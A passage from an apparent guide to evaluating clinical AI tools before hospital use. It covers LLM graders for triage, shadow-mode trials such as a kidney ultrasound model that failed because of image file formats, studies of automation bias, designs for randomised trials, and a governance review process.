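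For triage, it is safer to have the grader identify only the urgency level that a reply recommends. The hospital can then compare that level with the one its clinicians agreed on. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rechecked 15 disputed replies, and for all 15 their clinician agreed with at least one of two model graders about what the reply recommended. The clinician's own view of the right urgency fell within the study's accepted range for only six.

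Clinicians should label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's answers. Overall agreement has the same weakness as accuracy for a rare illness. If 10 of 200 replies are under-triaged and the grader marks all 200 as safe, it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

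Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 95%, so κ is zero. The hospital should also calculate the grader's sensitivity to under-triage, using extra examples from emergencies and from each language. By the rule of three, a grader that catches all of 60 independent under-triaged replies could still miss about 5% of such replies. For emergency cases, clinicians should therefore read every reply the grader marks as unclear and a random sample of those it marks as safe.

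### Agents that write in the patient record

An AI agent can give advice and also carry out steps in other software, such as adding a diagnosis to a patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Hyperscribe, which listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the health record. Hyperscribe does not triage patients. Several of the researchers worked for its maker, Canvas Medical.

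Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, most of them from real visits. The researchers used the rubrics to compare seven versions of the agent. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and 95% for the last three. The increase came when the team updated the underlying language models, after months of changes to the prompts and software had made little difference. A hospital can't assume that the next model update will also improve the agent's performance. Even after the increase, about a quarter of notes scored 81% or lower.

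Clinicians who used Hyperscribe in practice also submitted 107 comments over three months. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, but these figures don't measure how many notes contained errors. In one case, a patient described her father's psychiatric problems and the agent recorded them as hers. The agent completed 99.6% of its attempts after automatic retries, but this measures only whether its output was in the right format.

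Most of the work went into building the test, with clinicians spending 919 hours on the rubrics. Computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000, and testing another version cost about $3,600. A small hospital could not easily repeat this, but it could ask the developer for the results of every version and check a sample of its own visits. The primer on evaluation methods describes a suitable check, in which evaluators break the output into single statements and compare each with the source text.

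Errors in the record can also affect other tools. If an agent at the invented hospital recorded a father's heart disease as the patient's own, any risk score that used past diagnoses could be wrong. The hospital validated its risk score on records written by staff, so it should repeat the validation on records written by the agent before using the two together.

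## Running the tool silently on live patients

A tool that passed its tests on old records can still fail when the hospital connects it to live data. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, can expose such failures safely because the tool runs on data from current patients, but the people treating them don't see its output.

### What old records cannot show

Stored records are more complete than the data a tool receives during a patient's stay. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, studied a University of Michigan model that predicts which inpatients will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They had built it on a research database that received records between a day and a week after staff entered them. That was too slow for daily predictions, so they built a second data feed with a delay of less than eight hours. Staff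 may also backdate vital signs, so a reading timestamped 08:00 may have been entered later.

From July 2020 to June 2021, the model silently scored patients in 26,864 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before, a drop that could be due to chance. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and actual outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189, so the predicted risks were less accurate than before.

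The researchers concluded that most of the gap came from differences between the live and stored data feeds, rather than from the pandemic's changes to patients and their care. They could compare the two feeds over the same months once stored records for the silent period became available. Any hospital can do the same by rerunning the tool on the stored records of its silent trial. If the tool does well on those records but did badly live, the problem is probably in the live data feed.

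Sometimes a tool produces no score. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, report that over seven weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 attempts to run three heart-imaging models failed because the retrieved files did not include the type of image the model needed. Clinicians could already see these models' results, so this was not a silent trial, but one can find the same fault before anyone relies on the tool. Some of the 92 attempts may have involved patients whom the models were never meant to assess. A hospital has to separate those patients from the ones the tool should have scored, because excluding both groups would make the tool look better than it is.

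### The infant kidney study

The clearest example of a failure that appeared only in silent running comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Some of these infants need surgery, while others recover without it. To tell them apart, doctors typically repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have painful tests that expose them to radiation. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

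The researchers built the model from 1,643 kidney scans of 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of them. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new scans from clinic visits, while the doctors treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
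| First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, also saved in the original image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 scans, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney. Anyone who looked only at its sensitivity would have thought it perfect.

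The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the team had cropped and adjusted them like the old ones. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85, or 0.84 when the model wasn't given age and side. The paper's abstract lists all three differences as issues that the team corrected, but its results show that the file format caused nearly all of the failure. Further testing on the hospital's old images could not have revealed this problem, because those images were JPEGs.

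The researchers found the solution by experimenting on the same scans that produced the 0.85, so that figure is not an independent result. The second silent trial is more convincing because they fixed the image preparation and retrained the model before running it. Even then, specificity was 54%, and about four in five alerts were false. The 711 scans came from only 202 patients, and the analysis treated repeat scans of a child as independent, so the results are less certain than the published ranges suggest. The researchers also counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon operated on it, a decision that depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

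During the silent period, the researchers tested more than accuracy. The software took less than a minute to produce a prediction. About two-thirds of the 44 patients and families surveyed supported the use of AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

Bramley and colleagues used shadow mode to choose a tool's settings. The software checks chest X-rays for 124 findings, and a hospital has to decide in advance which findings will move an X-ray up the queue. They ran it silently in June and July 2024 on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that general practitioners had requested.

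Two months was too short to find out which of these patients had lung cancer. The researchers therefore calculated sensitivity from the older X-rays of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and used the silent run to count how many ordinary X-rays each setting would prioritise:

| Findings that move an X-ray up the queue | Known cancers prioritised | Ordinary X-rays prioritised | Estimated specificity |
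|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.0% |
| 32 chosen by a group of clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% | 79.1% |
| All 41 that the supplier and clinical leads rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 62.7% |

Using all 41 findings instead of the clinicians' 32 would have caught another 1.4% of the known cancers but moved about 2,250 more X-rays up the queue in two months.

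The specificity estimate depends on the assumed 1% rate of visible cancers, but assuming 0.5% or 2% changes it by less than one percentage point. The sensitivity estimate is less reliable because the older group included only cancers for which the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so it cannot show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The clinicians also chose the 32 findings using the same records that produced the results. The researchers acknowledge that this is calibration and that the tool may perform differently elsewhere.

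The trusts had approved this work as a service evaluation, and its results went into their DCB0160 safety case. A safety officer could use the results to state how many X-rays would move ahead of the others, instead of guessing.

### What most silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it identified. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 75 came from 16 countries. Nearly all 75 reported technical measures such as the AUROC or PPV. Far fewer described checking the tool's output against what clinicians established about the patients on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also contained less about how staff would interact with the tool and whether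 anyone had consulted the people it would affect. The missing checks are the more serious gap, because an AUROC is unreliable if the diagnoses used to calculate it are unreliable.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these trials or why they run them, and the review found no formal guidelines for conducting them. El Arab and colleagues likewise describe evidence from this phase as "conceptually unsettled". Buyers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that its tool has "completed a silent trial" until they have seen the protocol.

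An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is trying to fill the gap. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden, whose three-stage research framework includes silent evaluation, leads it. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that a silent trial can also test data security and workflow, help the hospital choose thresholds, measure fairness locally and involve patients. According to *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, the announcement of a talk by McCradden, the group is building a toolkit for hospitals and running a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to work towards agreement.

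McCradden wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine, as Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports. The kidney study is a good argument for this, because testing elsewhere would not have revealed a change in one hospital's image files. But if a law required silent trials before anyone had agreed on a standard for them, a hospital could comply by running the tool for two weeks and reporting an AUROC. A small hospital that sees only two ill patients a week would struggle to meet a demanding standard, unless the law let it pool its sensitivity results with those of other hospitals.

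### A protocol for the invented hospital

Without agreed guidance, the invented hospital has to write its own protocol. It could use these rules:

1. **Freeze the tool.** As in the local validation, the version and settings stay the same. If the developer updates the model, or the hospital repairs a fault that affects the scores, the count of patients starts again.
2. **Hide the output.** Scores must not appear in the patient record, the queue or any other screen that treating staff use. Someone outside the department checks the access logs every week.
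3. **Log every eligible visit.** The list comes from the hospital's registration system, because the tool's own log may leave out patients it never received. For each visit, the hospital records the inputs, when each one arrived, when the tool ran, the version, the score and any error.
4. **Review outcomes blind.** The clinicians who decide which patients were ill do not see the scores. They use the same definition of illness as in the local validation, and wait 30 days so that they can include patients who went home and came back.
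5. **Set pass marks in advance.** The hospital adds two to those from its local validation: the share of failed runs and the delay before a score appears. A late score for an ill patient counts as a miss, just as a missing one does.
6. **Decide what to do about a patient in danger.** The protocol names who may see a hidden alert, and when they may act on it.

Logging is easy to get wrong in a silent trial. Campanella and colleagues built software for silent trials in pathology and installed it at three institutions. When a run fails, the software can store a standard failure record so that the case stays in the results. It also detects slides it has already submitted to the same version of the model, which prevents double counting. The researchers suggest measuring how many eligible cases the system captures, how many runs fail and how long results take.

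The invented hospital sees about 15 ill patients a week, so it needs about 13 weeks to reach the 196 that its sample size calculation requires. Faults in the data feed will show up much sooner. The department has about 110 visits a day, so a tool that fails on 5% of them will fail five or six times on the first day. The hospital could therefore spend two weeks finding and fixing these faults before it starts the 13-week count. With the 30-day wait at the end, it would have a result after about 19 weeks. That covers only one season, so a trial from April to July would not show how well the tool works in winter.

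Suppose the trial ends with these results:

| What happened | Ill patients |
|---|---|
| The tool flagged the patient before a doctor had seen them | 149 |
| The tool flagged the patient after a doctor had seen them | 12 |
| The tool scored the patient but did not flag them | 25 |
| The tool never scored the patient | 10 |
| Total | 196 |

Among the 186 patients whom the tool scored, its sensitivity was 87% (95% confidence interval 82% to 91%), which would pass the hospital's mark of 80%. But the tool is supposed to help decide who sees a doctor at once, and it flagged only 149 of the 196 patients in time, or 76% (70% to 82%). Because that interval includes 80%, the result is inconclusive. The ten patients without a score suggest a fault in the data feed, and the 12 late alerts may reflect slow laboratory results. A lower threshold might help with the 25 patients whom the tool scored but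 did not flag, but not with the 22 whose scores were missing or whose alerts were late.

### When a hidden alert is right

During a silent trial, the tool may correctly flag an illness that staff have missed, but nobody will see the alert. This happened at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinics where Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without an AI tool. The tool ran in shadow mode for the comparison group. Staff filed five patient safety reports about that group's visits. In three of these cases, the tool had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these three patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

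The importance of those alerts is easier to see in hindsight than it would have been at the time. About 40% of visits in the comparison group (roughly 7,600 of 18,990) ended with a red alert unresolved, and someone watching live would have had to pick out the few that mattered most.

Ethical arguments for acting on an alert depend on the tool's accuracy. *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* argues that the duty to disclose a prediction grows when an algorithm can accurately identify someone at risk of a serious, treatable condition. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, on suicide prevention, suggests that a reliable prediction may make a danger legally or ethically "foreseeable". A hospital starting a silent trial does not know whether its tool is that accurate, so the duty to act is weak at first and becomes stronger if the trial shows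 that it is.

At the developer's error rates, the invented hospital's tool would raise about 167 correct alerts and 980 false ones in 13 weeks. In the earlier example, staff already suspected the illness in most of the patients whom the tool correctly flagged, which leaves about 32 whom an alert might have helped. If staff suspected none of the falsely flagged patients, an alert about someone they did not already suspect would be right only about once in 32 times. The hospital has four main ways of handling such alerts:

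- **Keep every alert hidden.** This gives the cleanest measurement, and patients receive the same care as they would have without the trial. But up to 32 of them may miss a useful warning.
- **Have an independent clinician review the highest scores live.** At the very high threshold in the local validation, the tool would raise about three alerts a day, and a third would be right. The reviewer could call the treating doctor when the record supports the alert. The hospital would need a reviewer day and night, and should analyse these patients separately because the call may change their care.
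- **Review alerts afterwards.** A weekly check could find a possible tumour on an X-ray that a radiologist reported as normal, in time for treatment. It would be useless for an illness that kills within hours. Someone must also be able to trace the patient, which is difficult if analysts receive only anonymised data, as they did in Manchester.
- **Check the results partway through.** People independent of the project could look at the results after eight weeks and end the silent phase early if the tool had clearly passed. By then the hospital would have seen about 120 ill patients, so the bar should be high. The tool would then move to supervised testing with clinicians, and not straight into routine use.

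The second option suits the invented hospital best because its patients may need treatment within minutes and the number of calls is manageable. If the hospital cannot staff the review, keeping the alerts hidden is defensible as long as it also checks the results partway through. Keeping them hidden for convenience after the tool has met every pass mark is much harder to defend.

The hospital should also decide what it will tell a family if a patient dies after a hidden alert. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that British clinicians have legal and professional obligations to be open after a patient is harmed. The hospital's lawyers should advise, preferably before the trial starts, on whether those obligations extend to an alert that nobody was meant to see.

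### What remains untested

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to a tool or whether patients will benefit. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial also cannot directly show a fall in workload or reporting times. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a tool can stay accurate and still bring no benefit, for example if its alerts no longer lead to action.

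At the start of Penda's comparison, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the share was similar whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Among clinicians who could see them, the share fell to 20%, but only after Penda had made the software more reliable, coached its staff and shown them how often they left alerts unresolved. Penda could not have predicted either the slow start or the improvement from the hidden alerts alone.

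## Testing the tool with the clinicians who will use it

Once staff can see the invented hospital's alerts, patients benefit only if someone notices an alert, judges it correctly and can act on it in time. The hospital has to test this with its own nurses and doctors.

### How an accurate tool can fail to help

Staff may ignore the alerts, because at the developer's error rates 85% of them are false and a nurse who dismisses every alert will usually be right. Staff may also trust the tool too much. It leaves 35,400 visits a year unflagged, and only 120 of those involve an ill patient, so a nurse who relaxes when there is no alert will be right 99.7% of the time and will rarely learn about the ill patients the tool missed.

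Advice can also arrive after staff have made the decision, as the 12 late alerts did in the silent trial. Or an alert may be correct and on time, but the department may have no free doctor, bed or scanner.

Google had practical problems of this kind in Thailand with software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers observed nurses using it in 11 clinics (confirm). Many clinics had no dark room, which made the photographs worse, and the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade (confirm). Nurses then had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even if they saw no sign of disease themselves. Uploading an image could take more than a minute, and when one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened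 about half as many patients as usual (confirm). Rejecting poor images was a reasonable precaution, but it left patients with extra journeys that the accuracy tests had not measured.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss of accuracy on those cases was probably about twice as large. About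 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap comes from correct advice helping one group, not from wrong advice harming the other.

An earlier experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* also found that experience helped. On its measure, wrong advice about ear infections misled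 medical students most and, overall, did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

Other studies have found more resistance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half the incorrect recommendations even though they said they trusted them less. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice.

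The difference may be partly due to how easily clinicians can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A dermatologist can look at the skin again, but a triage nurse has no quick way to check a risk score. The invented hospital should therefore plan for the less reassuring results.

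Explanations have had mixed effects. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
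| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step advice also gave the right diagnosis more often (80% of cases) than the first item on the list did (65%). When the researchers kept only cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step advice no longer had a significant advantage, although it still did better under another adjustment for correctness. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a separate randomised study in which explanations did not fully offset the harm from a biased model. A hospital should therefore test the exact screen its staff will see, since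 a careful-looking list of possibilities may mislead them more than a single answer.

In a trial in Pakistan, physicians showed automation bias even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias.

There is less evidence about whether clinicians should see the advice before or after making their own assessment. The sepsis paper sensibly recommends that they make their own assessment first, but none of the experiments above compared the two orders. Supporting clinicians before they decide is not enough on its own. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using software that did so were 62.5% accurate when its suggestion was right and 40.0% accurate when it was wrong.

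### Simulation, a small live trial and a randomised trial

The invented hospital can start with a simulation, which puts no patients at risk. Twenty-four of the nurses and doctors who will use the tool work through 30 old cases on a training copy of the record system. In ten of the cases, the patient was ill but the tool raised no alert. For each case, half of the staff see the tool's output and half do not. Staff therefore make 240 decisions about patients the tool missed, 120 with its output and 120 without it. That is enough to detect a fall from 70% to about 53% in the share of these patients that staff recognise as urgent. The true precision is somewhat lower than this calculation implies, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

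In the same session, the hospital can test whether seeing the output first changes staff's ratings by asking some of them to record their own rating before they see it. A third of the cases are ones the tool missed, far more than in real life, so staff may become suspicious and rely on the tool less than they would on a normal shift.

The next step is a small live trial in which staff see the alerts and a senior clinician reviews their decisions the same day. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about these early trials, in 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones (confirm). The items cover the users and their training, how the tool fitted into their work, its errors, any harm to patients and any changes made during the trial. Joshi and colleagues note that, under DECIDE-AI, researchers should explain their design choices in the context of the tool's clinical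 use. The hospital can use the guideline as a checklist when writing the trial protocol.

In six weeks, the hospital would have about 530 alerts and 92 ill patients. That is enough to measure how quickly staff respond and how much work the alerts create, but not enough to tell whether patients do better.

A randomised trial can answer that last question. It is worth the expense when the tool could delay someone's care or send them home, or when nobody has shown that similar tools help. Suppose 60% of ill patients now receive treatment within an hour and the hospital hopes to reach 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the trial needs about 350 ill patients in each group, or nearly 11 months of visits. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% of ill patients to 8% would take about 6,400 ill patients in total, or eight years of visits at this hospital.

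Randomizing individual patients would distort a triage trial. Moving a flagged patient forward pushes others back, including ill patients in the comparison group, so the tool would look better than it is. The hospital could instead randomize whole days, using the tool on some and not on others. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) did this at five NHS trusts in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. An ethics committee let them use notices instead of individual consent, and only one person opted out. Staff may still carry habits over from days with the tool to days without it.

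Randomising whole hospitals (a cluster-randomised trial) reduces that problem but needs more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With about two ill patients a day and an ICC of 0.05, randomising by day adds only about 6%. With 400 ill patients per hospital and an ICC of 0.01, randomising by hospital multiplies the number by five, to about 3,500 ill patients at nine hospitals.

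Hospitals can also alternate between working with a tool and without it. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is a plan for four British trusts to switch fracture-detection software on and off each month and count unnecessary referrals and repeat visits.

In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool and switch to it in random order. This design suits a health system that has already decided to introduce the tool everywhere. Because more sites use the tool as time passes, the analysis must separate its effect from other changes over the same period. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes such a trial at four Korean hospitals. Recruitment finished in March 2026, and the first results are expected to be submitted in 2027.

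| Test | What it can show | Rough cost | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether staff understand the output, and whether it misleads them | 36 hours of staff time, plus preparation | Staff with the tool recognise clearly fewer missed patients than staff without it |
| Small live trial | Response times, workload and overrides | Six weeks, and a senior clinician to review about 530 alerts | Serious harm linked to the tool, or urgent unflagged patients waiting beyond a set limit |
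| Trial randomised by day | Whether ill patients receive treatment sooner | About 11 months, ethics approval and a statistician | An independent committee finds clear evidence of harm |
| Trial randomised by hospital | The same, with less carry-over of habits | About 3,500 ill patients at nine hospitals | The same |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Effects during a planned introduction | Often a year or more, at several sites | Harm at the first sites, before the others switch |

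In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose that each move to a later stage should require acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to switch the tool off. The proposal is untested, but being able to switch the tool off is clearly useful. Someone should also check who has access to the tool during a trial. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 45 protocol violations after a settings error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to it.

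### What randomised trials have found for patients

The trial by Woznitza and colleagues is directly relevant to the Greater Manchester plan to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, although it used a different product. It covered 93,326 X-rays requested by general practitioners. Radiology staff could see the AI's findings every day, but the software prioritised abnormal X-rays only on some days. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the time to a CT scan did not change.

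The software saved 13 hours in a process that took about six weeks, and most of those weeks came after the X-ray report. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In their earlier, smaller study, radiographers read X-rays at once and sent patients for a same-day CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days. A hospital without that capacity may gain more from extra CT appointments than from a better algorithm.

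Low use can also cancel out a tool's benefit. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the practices that received them (95% confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher). Clinicians in those practices, which had about 702,000 registered patients, recorded only 12,725 examinations with the stethoscopes. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that the device added steps to appointments and did not connect well with patients' records.

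Medcalf also reports that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as other patients. But doctors chose whom to examine, and probably chose people they already suspected of having heart disease. A trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* has the same pattern. Software selected people for heart rhythm tests, and 5.63% of high-risk people in that group received a diagnosis, compared with 4.93% under usual care. That difference could be due to chance. Among those who took the tests, 9.41% received a diagnosis.

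Some trials have found benefits. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the software had classed as high risk, where a useful warning should make a difference. Of the randomised AI electrocardiogram trials in the review, only this one showed a benefit with deaths as its main outcome.

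*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combined three trials of software that screens for a weakly pumping heart and found 36% more new diagnoses. More diagnoses can lead to better treatment, but this result does not show that patients lived longer or felt better.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a breast screening trial of 105,915 Swedish women. It compared the usual two readers with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and also helped them detect cancers. Interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026), which met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers.

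None of these trials found clear harm to patients overall, but most could not have detected rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions across both groups, and warn that finding no difference between them does not show that the tool is equally safe. In their trial, antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

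### Whether a human decision-maker is a safeguard

Hospitals often answer concerns about a tool's errors by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. This arrangement protects patients only if the clinician has enough time, information and authority to disagree with the tool.

If each alert takes ten minutes, four alerts in a busy hour would take 40 minutes of a nurse's time, and the nurse would have to skip checks. The nurse also needs information that does not come from the tool, such as how the patient looks, and should be able to see which of the tool's inputs were missing or old. A nurse's authority to overrule the tool depends partly on the software, because staff will have an incentive to accept an alert if accepting it takes one click but dismissing it requires a written reason. Nurses must also be able to move an unflagged patient forward without asking permission.

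The hospital can measure whether the safeguard works, but the override rate, the share of alerts that staff reject, is not enough. These are two possible results from the six-week live trial, in which 78 of 529 alerts were right:

| | Staff judge alerts well | Staff reject alerts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 450 (85%) | 450 (85%) |
| Overrides that were correct | 440 (98%) | 383 (85%) |
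| Correct alerts overridden | 10 of 78 (13%) | 67 of 78 (86%) |

In both cases the override rate is 85%, and most overrides are correct because most alerts are false. Only the last row shows that the second group of staff rejected nearly all the useful warnings. To calculate that row, the hospital needs a blind review of outcomes, as in the silent trial. It should also review the 14 or so ill patients the tool did not flag in those six weeks, and count how many of them staff treated as urgent anyway.

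Clinicians in Kenya seem to have rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Experts judged 716 of 1,000 decisions on whether to follow AI Consult's red alerts to be unjustified. They had rated all but 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were about sound advice.

In the British X-ray trial, human readers caught some cancers and missed others. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI's result and the original report differed, and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, apparently because it treats 1,756 unreviewed X-rays as needing action.) Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, 22 had an X-ray that the AI classed as normal and the human reader classed as abnormal. Another 53 had an X-ray that only the AI classed as abnormal, and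 their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. The AI may have marked something other than the cancer in some of these cases, and the researchers knew of only a few definite human errors.

Clinicians using an AI tool can also perform worse than the tool alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

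This result undermines the assumption that human review can only make a tool safer, but it does not justify removing the clinician. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patients in those cases and written down the relevant facts, which is much of the work in an emergency department. At the invented hospital, acting on every alert without a human check would send doctors to 451 patients without the illness in six weeks. If the hospital finds that its staff often reject correct alerts, it could require a second clinician to agree before anyone dismisses an alert with a very high score.

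## The governance review: approve, restrict or refuse

By this stage the invented hospital has results from old records, a bias audit, a silent trial and a small live trial. Someone now has to weigh missed cases and false alerts against nurses' time, cost and the questions the tests left open, and then approve the tool, restrict its use or refuse it.

### From request to decision

Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, describe how Advocate Health, a large American health system, handles requests:

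1. **Intake.** The clinical leader who wants the tool describes the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits and the worst that could happen. The same person supplies the evidence and any FDA authorisation.
2. **Low-risk screen.** A data scientist answers ten questions, such as whether the tool could do more than minor harm, handles sensitive data or gives output that its users would struggle to explain. A single "yes" leads to an in-depth review.
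3. **In-depth review.** The data scientist and the clinical leader answer up to 16 questions on evidence, fairness, regulation and human oversight, and rate the tool as moderate or high risk.
4. **Committee decision.** A high-risk tool goes to a governance committee. The committee can allow it under strict conditions, allow only a pilot or research study, or refuse it.

About half of the tools reviewed so far have passed the screen as low risk. Few of these can have been triage or diagnostic tools, because one of the ten screening questions is whether the tool supports the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease.

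In the in-depth review, one high-risk answer makes the tool high risk. Wells and colleagues chose this rule over a total score because good marks on many questions can hide a serious failing on one. The invented hospital's tool would be high risk for three reasons: a missed case could be fatal, the tool needs local validation, and the audit results were too inconclusive to show whether it works as well for patients who need an interpreter as for those who don't.

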